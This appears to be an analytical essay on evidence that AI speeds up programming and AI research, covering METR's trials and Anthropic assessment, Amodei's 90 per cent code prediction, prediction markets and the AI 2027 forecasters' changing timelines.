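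According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current speedup. On that guess, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, or 1.3 times if the 1.4 figure is right.

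Outsiders cannot check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, citing the risk of helping competitors, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR took no payment, but it disclosed that one team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so the finding may not extend to messier work.

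A forecasting question about whether AI had doubled Anthropic's pace of research would have been very hard to settle. In August, the company said publicly that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same document, the company gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that it had passed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

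This time, at least one prominent forecast appears to have been too low. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. However, METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3, the top of that range.

To speed up a company's progress by a given amount, AI must speed up its researchers' work by more, because research also depends on computing power. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons that doubling overall progress requires better algorithms to arrive two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding them, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. She raises this to about ten because the easy ideas run out sooner, and notes that Anthropic's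 staff informally report a gain of about twelve times. The match between these figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because if progress sped up by 1.4 times instead of two, the calculation would give only about three times before the increase for easy ideas running out. METR's 2025 trial is also a strong reason to distrust self-reports.

Anthropic said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) made the more cautious estimate that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming that a line of code was worth as much as before. He stressed that some colleagues disagreed. The assumption about the value of a line is doubtful, because developers in the 2025 trial wrote 47 per cent more lines per hour of expected work when they could use AI.

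### Why the results differ

Better models explain part of the difference between a 19 per cent slowdown and a doubling of pull requests, but the studies also measured different things. METR's trials fixed each task in advance and measured how long it took. This prevents developers from padding their output, but it leaves out the work people would have skipped without agents, which is a large benefit of using them.

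Suppose an agent lets a developer build an internal dashboard in one hour instead of five. The developer is five times as fast, but would never have spent five hours on it, so the dashboard is worth less than five hours of ordinary work. If it is worth two hours of ordinary work, the agent has doubled the value the developer produces in that hour. The count of pull requests would rise by one, and a trial that fixed tasks in advance might never include the dashboard.

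METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 and asked about speed and value separately. Respondents reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work, depending on the question. These self-reported gains may be too high, but one would expect value to rise less than speed if people were using AI for many tasks of modest value.

Agents also save less time for developers who already know the code, which helps explain both the first trial's slowdown and the small gains in the company's older code. Average gains should therefore depend on how much of a developer's work is in new projects, which AI also makes easier to start.

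### How a "useful to developers" question would have resolved

Suppose someone had asked in early 2025 whether AI would raise developers' output by at least 20 per cent, and whether it would double it. The answers depend on the measure. For the two trials, the gain is the time taken without AI divided by the time taken with it, so an 18 per cent time saving becomes 1 / 0.82, or 1.22.

| Measure | Gain (1 = no change) | At least 20%? | At least double? | Published |
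|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, developers' own estimate | 1.25 | YES | NO | July 2025 |
| First trial, measured | 0.84 | NO | NO | July 2025 |
| Second trial, original developers | 1.22 | YES, barely | NO | February 2026 |
| Second trial, new developers | 1.04 | NO | NO | February 2026 |
| METR's survey, value of work | 1.4 to 2 | YES | Depends on the question | May 2026 |
| GitHub commits | 2.8 | YES | YES | May 2026 |
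| Software releases | 1.3 | YES | NO | May 2026 |
| Total use of apps | about 1 | NO | NO | May 2026 |
| One company's pull requests | 2.09 | YES | YES | July 2026 |
| The part linked to AI use | 1.46 | YES | NO | July 2026 |
| Model progress at Anthropic | 1.9 | YES | NO, narrowly | November 2026 |

Only the raw counts of commits and pull requests clearly reach double, while the self-reported value in METR's survey does so only at the top of its range. Of the other figures, Anthropic's comes closest, but it describes the progress of the whole company's models, which depends on more than developers' output. METR's maintainer study does not belong in the table because it tested agents working alone. If the question had been whether maintainers would accept agents' patches as readily as people's, it would have resolved NO in March 2026.

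The closing date could also have changed the answer. At the end of 2025, METR's first trial was the most rigorous evidence on experienced developers' own projects. A judge who relied on it would have said NO, although it had tested tools that many developers had since replaced. In February 2026, a judge relying on the second trial could have justified YES, NO or N/A, because METR gave two different estimates and trusted neither. By July, most measures of output supported YES at the 20 per cent level. Some of the gain had come earlier, since the company in the study by He and colleagues reached its target in April, three months before the result was made public.

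## The prediction that AI would write 90 per cent of code

AI companies often report the share of their code that AI writes, which is a simpler measure than hours saved or software released. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. That autumn he said this had come true at Anthropic, while an outside researcher put the figure there at about 50 per cent. Both figures could be correct if they were counted differently.

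### What Amodei said

Amodei made the prediction on 10 March 2025 while answering a question about jobs at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, which published the transcript as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He said a world where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" was not far off, and added, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". In twelve months, he said, "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. The 90 per cent was therefore due between 10 June and 10 September 2025, and the possible 100 per cent by 10 March 2026.

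The word "may" makes the twelve-month part of the prediction almost impossible to get wrong, and some press coverage dropped it. Three days later, *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) ran a photo caption reporting, without the qualifier, that Amodei predicted AI would be writing all code in a year.

Amodei also said that programmers would still have to decide what the app was for, make the main design decisions, fit the new code to other people's, and judge whether a design was secure. He expected their productivity to rise as long as those tasks remained, although he thought AI would eventually take them over too. So he was not predicting that companies would soon need 90 per cent fewer programmers, as many people assumed. In the autumn he said that a company where Claude writes 90 per cent of the code usually needs "just as many software engineers",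 and possibly more, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*.

He did not say whose code he meant or how to count it. The prediction was bold even for his own company. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude's share of merged code was in the low single digits before the company released Claude Code in February 2025.

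### How one week's work gives 50 or 90 per cent

Suppose a team merges 2,000 lines of code in a week, in 20 pull requests. An agent writes 1,000 of the lines, in 14 small pull requests. Developers write the other 1,000 in six larger ones, and autocomplete supplies half of the characters in those. The agent also writes 8,000 lines of scripts that the team runs once, to check data or plot a result, and then deletes. If all lines are equally long, AI's share of the week's work is:

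| What counts | Calculation | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Merged lines written by the agent | 1,000 / 2,000 | 50% |
| Merged pull requests written by the agent | 14 / 20 | 70% |
| Merged characters, including autocomplete | 1,500 / 2,000 | 75% |
| All useful lines, including the scripts | 9,000 / 10,000 | 90% |

A company that wanted to look advanced could report the last figure without lying.

A Google statistic about characters of code has been mistaken for one about lines. The company's researchers reported that AI code completion supplied 50 per cent of the characters in its code, and that engineers accepted 37 per cent of the suggestions. In July 2025, someone in an online debate about AI forecasts cited this as proof that AI now generated half of Google's lines of code. Another commenter pointed out that the figure described a better form of autocomplete. If a tool finished the second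 half of every line, it would supply half of the characters without writing one complete line. The commenter also guessed that a standard Linux terminal, with no AI, completed 15 to 20 per cent of what they typed into it.

Counting lines of code can overstate how much agents contribute, because they tend to use more lines. Kwa raised the possibility that AI code is more than twice as long as human code that does the same thing. If developers and agents each built half of a product's features and the agents' code was twice as long, the agents would have written 67 per cent of the lines.

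### The argument in autumn 2025

In September 2025, when the six months were up, Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. He complained that people thought his prediction had failed "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers". He then told Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei answered "on many teams" but "not uniformly". Several news articles reported his claim without this qualification.

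Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined these statements a little over seven months after the prediction. It concluded that AI wrote around 90 per cent of merged lines on a minority of Anthropic's teams, but about 50 per cent across the company. The share was probably closer to 90 per cent if all code that was at all useful was counted, including single-use scripts. The estimate relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, which outsiders can't check. But Anthropic later confirmed the main reason for the gap, writing that its leaders' public estimates of 90 per cent or more included scripts and experimental code.

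To judge the prediction, Redwood Research counted code that employees committed in the course of work they did or might plausibly have done themselves. It included extra work that nobody would have bothered with before, such as a web page for viewing one experiment's results, but excluded material that models generated for training other models. Under this rule the prediction was false on 10 September 2025, and Redwood Research expected it to take 9 to 15 months to come true, instead of three to six.

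*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* called its focus on Anthropic charitable to Amodei, who had said "the code" without limiting it to his company. A LessWrong commenter doubted this, arguing that building AI is fairly complex work, so if AI wrote 90 per cent of all code, its share at Anthropic should be lower. But Anthropic's staff also had early access to the models and a commercial reason to use them as much as possible. The available figures suggest that these factors outweighed the complexity of the work, since surveys of the wider industry gave lower shares than Redwood Research's 50 per cent for Anthropic.

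The Information asked Claude to grade the prediction, and Claude gave it an F. Claude estimated from industry surveys that AI generated about 40 per cent of all code but only 20 to 25 per cent of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence for those exact numbers, but no survey was close to 90 per cent. The start-up founder Rahul Sonwalkar told the publication that he wouldn't be surprised if the figure were 90 per cent for front-end code, the part of a website or app that users see.

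To score the prediction, Redwood Research read "three to six months" as a median of four and a half months, which implies roughly a 65 per cent chance of it coming true within six. Because it did not, the prediction gets a Brier score of 0.42, worse than the 0.25 for a coin flip. Redwood Research guessed that its own forecast would have beaten Amodei's by a little over one bit, meaning it would have given slightly more than twice the probability to what actually happened. On the six-month deadline alone, that would be just over 70 per cent for a miss, against Amodei's 35. This is a modest win, and Redwood Research reconstructed its forecast after the fact. It was more troubled that Amodei had not plainly admitted the error.

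### Claims of 100 per cent

In January 2026, some engineers reported that they no longer wrote code by hand. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, who said he had not made even small edits by hand for more than two months. He had submitted 22 pull requests one day and 27 the day before. That is about 20 minutes per pull request over two eight-hour days, so he was presumably running several agents at once and checking their work quickly. An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon also said that AI wrote 100 per cent of his code.

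Cherny is in charge of Claude Code, so he is not a typical user of it. He said the figure was "pretty much 100%" for the rest of Anthropic too, but a company spokesperson told Nolan it was 70 to 90 per cent, and about 90 per cent for Claude Code's own code.

Reported shares for whole companies and for the wider industry were lower:

| Period | Whose code, and what counts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
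| October 2024 | New code at Google | 25% |
| April 2025 | Code at Microsoft | about 30% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Senior developers' estimates of their AI-assisted code | 23.5% on average |
| Autumn 2025 | New code at Google | 50% |
| October 2025 | Merged lines at Anthropic, outside estimate | about 50% |
| 2025 | Professionals' estimates of code AI wrote or "significantly assisted" | 42% on average |
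| January 2026 | Python functions on GitHub, United States | about 29% |
| January 2026 | Code at Anthropic | 70–90% |
| April 2026 | New code at Google | 75% |
| May 2026 | Merged lines at Anthropic | over 80% |

Google's figures come from The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, which adds that human developers review the code. The 42 per cent comes from the software company Sonar's survey of 1,149 people. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites that survey and notes that nobody has measured the share for the whole industry. The GitHub figure comes from a study in *Science*, which is better evidence than the surveys because it counts actual code, though it covers only one language. If Amodei meant code in general, his prediction clearly failed, because all the industry figures are far below 90 per cent.

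At Anthropic, the prediction may have come true about eight months late. The company calls its figure for May 2026 conservative, because its system misses some of Claude's lines and the lines not credited to Claude include some that ordinary software generated. If Claude wrote 82 per cent of merged lines, people wrote 9 per cent and ordinary software generated the other 9 per cent, Claude's share without the software-generated lines would be 82/91, or 90 per cent.

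Google DeepMind released a more informative number in October 2026, with Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that AI wrote most of DeepMind's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The two figures are compatible because AI can write every line of a change and still need a person to choose the approach or reject the first attempt. They also bear on Amodei's newer prediction, made in January, that AI might be six to twelve months away from doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish. Nine months later, only about one in eight code changes at DeepMind went through without human help.

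### The market on a 98 per cent report

No prominent market seems to have covered the 90 per cent claim itself. The closest was Richard Branman's Manifold market on whether a major tech company other than Anthropic would report before 1 April 2026 that AI generated at least 98 per cent of its code. According to Accrue, a site that tracks prediction markets, 59 people traded about Ṁ11,000 on it, and the last price was 4 per cent.

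Because the question was about what a company reports, it could be resolved without measuring how much code AI wrote. But this meant traders were betting partly on what executives would choose to announce. If someone senior at OpenAI had made a loose remark like Cherny's "pretty much 100%", that might have been enough for YES. Roon's post was not enough because it covered only one person's code.

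The low price was reasonable. Google's latest figure was 50 per cent, and a company that counted only merged code would have found 98 per cent hard to reach, since some of that code comes from neither people nor AI. Google's next announcement, on 22 April, came three weeks after the deadline, and its figure was still 23 points below 98 per cent. NO therefore looks like the right answer, but on 11 June Accrue still listed the market as closed and unresolved. It showed none of Branman's five markets as resolved, including one about a mathematics contest held the previous summer. A trader who bought NO at 0.96 would have earned about 4 per cent, but would have had to wait at least ten weeks after the deadline to collect it.

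### A high share and a useful agent

The share of Anthropic's merged code written by AI rose from a few per cent to over 80 per cent in about 15 months. This is strong evidence that developers find the code good enough to keep, at least when they work for the company that builds and sells the agent.

A high share of AI-written code doesn't mean that programmers write less code themselves. If Anthropic's engineers had kept writing as many lines by hand as before, and Claude had written the rest of their eightfold output, Claude's share would have been 87.5 per cent. Many of them have in fact stopped typing code, but the share alone isn't enough to tell whether agents replace a programmer's work or add to it.

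Nor does a share of 90 per cent imply a tenfold gain in productivity. Redwood Research guessed that the gain would be less than twofold, because AI lets people cheaply produce a lot of code of very low value. One reader objected that developers are still responsible for the quality of what they merge, and expected at least a fourfold gain. The disagreement comes down to how much the extra code is worth. Suppose developers write as much as before and agents add nine lines for each of theirs:

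- If an added line is worth a tenth as much as an ordinary one, total output rises 1.9 times.
- For output to rise fourfold, an added line must be worth a third as much.
- Output rises tenfold only if every added line is worth as much as an ordinary one.

Kwa suggested that code nobody would have written before AI might be worth 5 to 20 per cent as much as normal code, which would mean a gain of 1.5 to 2.8 times. Code that replaces what people would have written anyway is worth more, so the reader's estimate isn't absurd.

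In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, from early 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the general objection with Amodei. Patel said that compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, already write "all the lines of software" in one sense, but nobody measures a programmer's productivity that way. Amodei agreed. He maintained that his prediction had come true "at least at some places", this time specifying lines of code, but called it "a very weak criterion". He then listed stronger ones: AI writes all of the code, AI does 90 per cent of a software engineer's tasks from start to finish, AI does all of today's tasks, and finally demand for engineers falls by 90 per cent. The tasks include setting up computers, testing features and writing memos, which add little or nothing to a share of code.

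Those other tasks can also limit what a company gains from faster coding. Anthropic has found that human review is now a bottleneck. A Google employee quoted in 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* said that AI had removed the delay in writing code and that "everything else has become the bottleneck", including tests, builds and waiting for a reviewer.

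## The AI 2027 scenario's superhuman coder

A month after Amodei's prediction about lines of code, a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published a more ambitious one. In its story *AI 2027*, a fictional AI company called OpenBrain has an AI by March 2027 that codes better than its best engineer. Most of the story's forecasters expected this to take at least a year longer. In December 2025 they moved their dates later, and during 2026 they moved them earlier again. By November 2026 they thought AI would probably become able to replace even a company's AI researchers in 2027.

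### Coding in the scenario

In the scenario, coding agents in mid-2025 take instructions over workplace chat and make substantial code changes on their own, sometimes saving hours or days. But they are unreliable, and people swap stories about tasks the agents have bungled. The best ones cost hundreds of dollars a month. In a footnote, AI 2027 forecasts a score of 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified.

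By early 2026, OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster with its agent, which AI 2027 compares to "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management". Late that year, the job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its superhuman coder, which do the work of 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times human speed. Algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast, because extra coding helps less and less when other parts of the research limit progress.

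*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the research behind the date, defines a superhuman coder as an AI system that can do the coding for AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has research engineers, using 5 per cent of its computing budget. A company with 200 research engineers would have 6,000 agents, with the output of 180,000 copies of its best engineer. The definition doesn't cover deciding which experiments to run. A system counts once a company has developed it internally, so outsiders might not know when that happens.

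After allowing for everything they could think of, Lifland gave a median date of 2030 for the superhuman coder and Jurkovic gave 2028. A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* therefore found the scenario's title "very odd", since by the forecasters' own beliefs events would probably contradict the warning just before people needed it. The reply was that 2027 was roughly the forecasters' most likely single year. The most likely year can be earlier than the median because a milestone can't arrive in the past but might take decades, which pulls the median later. Many readers, however, took 2027 as the prediction.

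### The market on January 2027

One of those readers opened a market, Manifold's *As predicted by AI 2027, will AI surpass all living humans* (2025), on whether AI would beat everyone at coding by January 2027. The date came from the scenario's website, where a chart for that month gave AI a higher coding score than any living person. The story is less clear, because its best AI in January is "almost as good as the top human experts" at research engineering and the superhuman coder arrives in March. Even a trader who expected events to follow the story exactly could have had a reason to bet on NO.

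The market resolves NO if people can do any economically valuable coding task that AI can't. An unsaturated benchmark is enough evidence for NO if it contains a single task that a person can complete and AI can't. In April 2025 a trader commented that superhuman coding also requires setting priorities, and that the market might resolve YES early if the criteria ignored this. The creator then ruled that an agent must be able to replace any developer completely, including in designing architecture, monitoring systems and debugging live products. The trader agreed with the decision but pointed out that it differed from the original criteria.

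The clarified question has little in common with Lifland and Jurkovic's milestone. It exempts technical work specific to AI research, which is the only work their definition covers. It includes prioritising but sets no standard for speed or cost. It also depends on what people can demonstrate publicly, so the market could correctly resolve NO even if an AI company had a secret superhuman coder in January 2027.

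A copy of the Manifold page archived on 2 August 2025 shows a price of 40 per cent, with 38 traders and a volume of Ṁ2,735. A single Ṁ10 bet had moved the price from 39 to 45 per cent, so it hardly reflected a firm consensus. The price was also high compared with the forecasts that inspired the market. Lifland and Jurkovic each gave about a 10 per cent chance that a superhuman coder would arrive by 2026, and the market's standard was harder to meet than theirs in most respects.

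By 11 June 2026 the price was 8 per cent, with 54 traders and about Ṁ4,000 in volume, according to Accrue's *Markets by Richard Branman*. Agents had improved faster than many people expected in the meantime, but the deadline was under eight months away and an agent still had to be able to replace any developer completely. Even 8 per cent looks too high, because in September the leading models still failed almost a fifth of SWE-bench Pro, whose problems people had already solved, and under the written criteria that alone would resolve the market to NO.

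### From a time horizon to a date

To get from METR's trend to a date, a forecaster needs the current time horizon, its doubling time, the horizon that would be long enough to replace a human coder, and a guess about whether doublings will speed up. The summary in *AI 2027* starts with an 80 per cent horizon of 30 minutes and a doubling time of four months. The required horizon is a little over a year, and each doubling is 15 per cent easier than the last. If "easier" means that it takes 15 per cent less time, and a working year is 2,000 hours, the calculation is:

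- Going from half an hour to 2,000 hours is a 4,000-fold increase, or about 12 doublings.
- At a steady four months each, they would take 48 months, until spring 2029.
- With each doubling 15 per cent shorter, they take 4 × (1 − 0.85¹²) / 0.15, or about 23 months, which is March 2027 if the count starts in April 2025.

The assumed speed-up therefore brings the date forward by two years. It also means the date barely depends on the required horizon. Under this formula, even infinitely many doublings take less than 27 months (4 / 0.15), so raising the requirement from one year to ten adds less than two months, compared with more than a year if each doubling took the same time.

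The forecasters expected the growth of horizons to speed up for three reasons. People find the step from one-month to two-month tasks smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks, AI would help with AI research, and horizons had grown faster since 2024, though this last reason was based on only a few models.

Lifland and Jurkovic's full simulation used more cautious assumptions. It started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15-minute horizon and gave only a 40 to 45 per cent chance that doublings would get shorter before counting any help from AI. It also allowed about four months for making agents cheap and fast enough. Lifland thought agents would need a horizon of ten years on tasks like METR's, with an 80 per cent range from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's central estimate was six weeks. Because these estimates differ so much, the method can't give a precise date unless doublings shorten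 so quickly that the required horizon hardly matters.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) links the time horizon to effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for better algorithms. The model estimates how much effective compute a company needs to automate coding, and when it will have that much. Slower growth in chips, investment or staff moves the date later, while help from AI moves it earlier. The new milestone, the Automated Coder, is an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. This is easier to reach than a superhuman coder because the AI doesn't have to be 30 times faster.

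### Later dates, then earlier ones

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 to 2030, the range for the scenario's authors | 2030 |
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 | Probably in 2027 |

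Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project. The superhuman AI researcher in the last row is a harder milestone than the Automated Coder because it replaces a company's researchers as well as its programmers.

With Lifland's central settings, the December model moved the forecast for the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributed about two years of this delay to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. Slower growth in computing power and staff, the need to run experiments, and new values for the time-horizon trend each added about a year. Most of the change therefore came from correcting the model, and little from agents doing worse than expected.

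One correction fixed a programming mistake. Suppose AI speeds up research by a factor of 1.1 today and 8.5 once it is a superhuman coder. The forecasters meant to interpolate the gain above 1, so halfway there the factor would be 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87. Their code interpolated the whole factor instead, giving √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. Lifland and Jurkovic later estimated that the bug had moved their model's median by about nine months.

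Three months later the dates moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. METR's revised tasks and newly measured models supported these cuts. Kokotajlo also lowered the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, a personal judgement that could not be checked against any measurement. Lowering the horizon removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at the new rate.

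The longest 80 per cent horizon that April was 1.5 hours. Reaching 2,000 hours from there requires 10.4 doublings, which would take until autumn 2029 at a steady four months each. Kokotajlo's median was more than a year earlier, so his forecast still depended on the doublings speeding up.

### How closely events followed the story

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace the scenario predicted. They later raised this to 75 per cent. By August they put it at 70 to 90 per cent, depending on which measures they counted and how they combined them. The scenario has coding automated at the start of 2027, about 21 months after it was published. At 75 per cent of the predicted pace, that would take 28 months, until August 2027.

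SWE-bench Verified was one of the clearest misses, with a top score of 74.5 per cent in mid-2025 against the predicted 85. The share of the predicted gain that agents achieved depends on the starting score. Lifland and Kokotajlo started from 72 per cent, so agents gained 2.5 of the predicted 13 points. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* put the best score at publication at around 65, which would mean they gained 9.5 of 20 points. OpenAI's codex-1 had come close to 85 when allowed eight attempts at each problem, but a developer would still have had to work out which attempt was right.

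The forecast for the 80 per cent time horizon can count as a success or a failure, depending on the baseline. The horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the forecasters' April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they originally published, which contained an error and did not match the model. Lifland and Kokotajlo also lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up research when the story began, so the research speed-up was well behind schedule. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.

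The AI 2027 forecasters judged their description of useful but unreliable agents fairly accurate, although giving agents instructions over workplace chat had not become especially common. This is plausible given what developers reported about agents that year, but the forecasters were grading their own scenario. AI Digest's survey is a fairer test of their judgement because it compared them with outsiders. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, three of the group's staff finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in the forecasts for 2025. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so the results gave little reason to trust either side more.

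### The switch to uplift and revenue

In August 2026 the group stopped relying mainly on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They instead gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies, and also used company revenue.

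The simple version of the new method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, because an uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or 4.25, doublings, or about 21 months. On these estimates, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

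The weak point is the estimate of present uplift, because the evidence for it ranged widely. The same calculation gives the spring of 2030 if uplift starts at 1.04, the lower estimate in METR's second trial, and September 2027 if it starts at 4, the average that Anthropic's employees reported in April. That range of dates is much narrower than the one for the required time horizon, so the switch to uplift was an improvement, although nobody has measured uplift well enough to know its doubling time.

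Kokotajlo was struck that horizons, uplift and revenue gave him "basically the same answer, independently". But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before choosing his inputs for it. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be. The group also said its dates assume companies go as fast as they technically can, which Manifold's traders couldn't take for granted.

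### The forecasters who expected 2033

Some of the strongest early doubts came from people who had worked on the original forecast. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed to *Timelines Forecast* but put its median for a superhuman coder in 2033. Schwarz, in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, explained that his team agreed fairly closely with the others about when agents would match the best people on the machine-learning problems in RE-Bench. They disagreed about how much would be left to do after that:

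| Remaining difficulty | FutureSearch | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| Changing very large codebases | 11 months | 3 months |
| Working without tests or other quick feedback | 18.3 | 4.5 |
| Becoming cheap and fast enough | 13.5 | 6.5 |
| Other gaps, such as coordination between agents | 14.7 | 4.3 |

The differences add up to a little over three years. The largest concerned feedback. Schwarz argued that if a task takes a person six months, producing training examples or checking an agent's attempts may also take months. He also expected the cost of running a model to fall tenfold a year, while the other forecasters assumed about fiftyfold.

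Later evidence supports him on feedback. Redwood Research estimates that agents' horizons are about 20 times longer on easily checked software tasks, which is 4.3 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, agents would need about 17 months to do as well on METR's ordinary tasks, close to FutureSearch's 18.3. This check is rough because METR's tasks are also scored automatically.

### Redwood's test of Anthropic's forecast

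In March 2025, Anthropic gave an even earlier date than *AI 2027*. It told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems at least as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. In late 2025, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* set out a test for this forecast. Powerful AI would have to automate virtually all AI research, virtually all the remote scientific work at most individual companies or labs, and most white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. The forecast would be wrong if AI clearly could do none of these by the start of July 2027. The essay gave the forecast about a 6 per cent chance of coming true.

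Waiting until 2027 would leave little time to react, so the essay's author worked backwards to earlier milestones. He took the events of *AI 2027*, compressed them into about 60 per cent of the time, and arrived at a schedule that Anthropic might expect:

| Month | Speed of research engineers | Company tasks AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | About an hour and a half |
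| March 2026 | 1.8 times | A day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Many months |
| December 2026 | Engineering fully or almost fully automated | |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI | |

The author expected progress to be three or four times slower, so December 2026 would look like the row for March. His main reason was METR's trend, which pointed to a 50 per cent horizon of only 16 hours by the end of 2026. He also expected the last few missing skills to take time, since an agent can do most engineering impressively and still not be able to do all of it.

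Redwood Research argued that even if AI made engineers ten times as fast, overall AI progress might be only about 70 per cent faster, because it also depends on experiments and good ideas. A sudden breakthrough could change the trend, but the author thought breakthroughs that large came about once a decade. He had more sympathy for people who distrusted the trend altogether, because agents had barely been able to do software engineering 18 months earlier, and another 18 months of such progress might be enough to automate it.

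By November 2026, agents were well ahead of his expectations. GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of about 40 hours on METR's new tasks. As a rule of thumb, Redwood halves METR's figures to estimate performance on a company's own tasks, which gives 20 hours, or two and a half working days. On a logarithmic scale, Anthropic's forecast put agents at that level in mid-April, so they were about seven months behind it. In Redwood Research's later essay on easily checked tasks, the same author wrote that he now expected faster progress in 2026.

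### The revision of November 2026

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project took METR's investigation of Anthropic to mean that AI was making the company's progress 1.7 times as fast, a level it reached five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. By Redwood's arithmetic, that speedup would correspond to engineers working about ten times as fast, which is beyond the September row of the schedule. The comparison is loose because AI can also help researchers choose and interpret experiments.

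All the forecasters now thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. Extending the recent pace gave July or September 2027. Extending employees' reports of how much AI sped them up gave mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to simulations that matched a speed-up of 1.7, gave February 2027. Programmers would become replaceable no later than researchers, so each date also implies an Automated Coder by that time.

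The evidence for such a large change is thin. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November at less than 4 per cent. That could mean the model was wrong, but it is also a reason to doubt the estimate. Suppose METR had a 60 per cent chance of reporting a speed-up that large if it was real and a 10 per cent chance if it wasn't. Someone who had trusted the model should then have raised the probability that it was real from 4 per cent to only 20 per cent. The forecasters instead concluded that the model was probably wrong, though they could not settle on how.

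METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. At the low end of its range, a total speed-up of 1.3, AI would contribute a factor of only about 1.24, which is much less alarming. Cotra warned that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year, and Mowshowitz described AI research as several months ahead of *AI 2027*. But both were responding to the same METR report, so their agreement adds little independent support.

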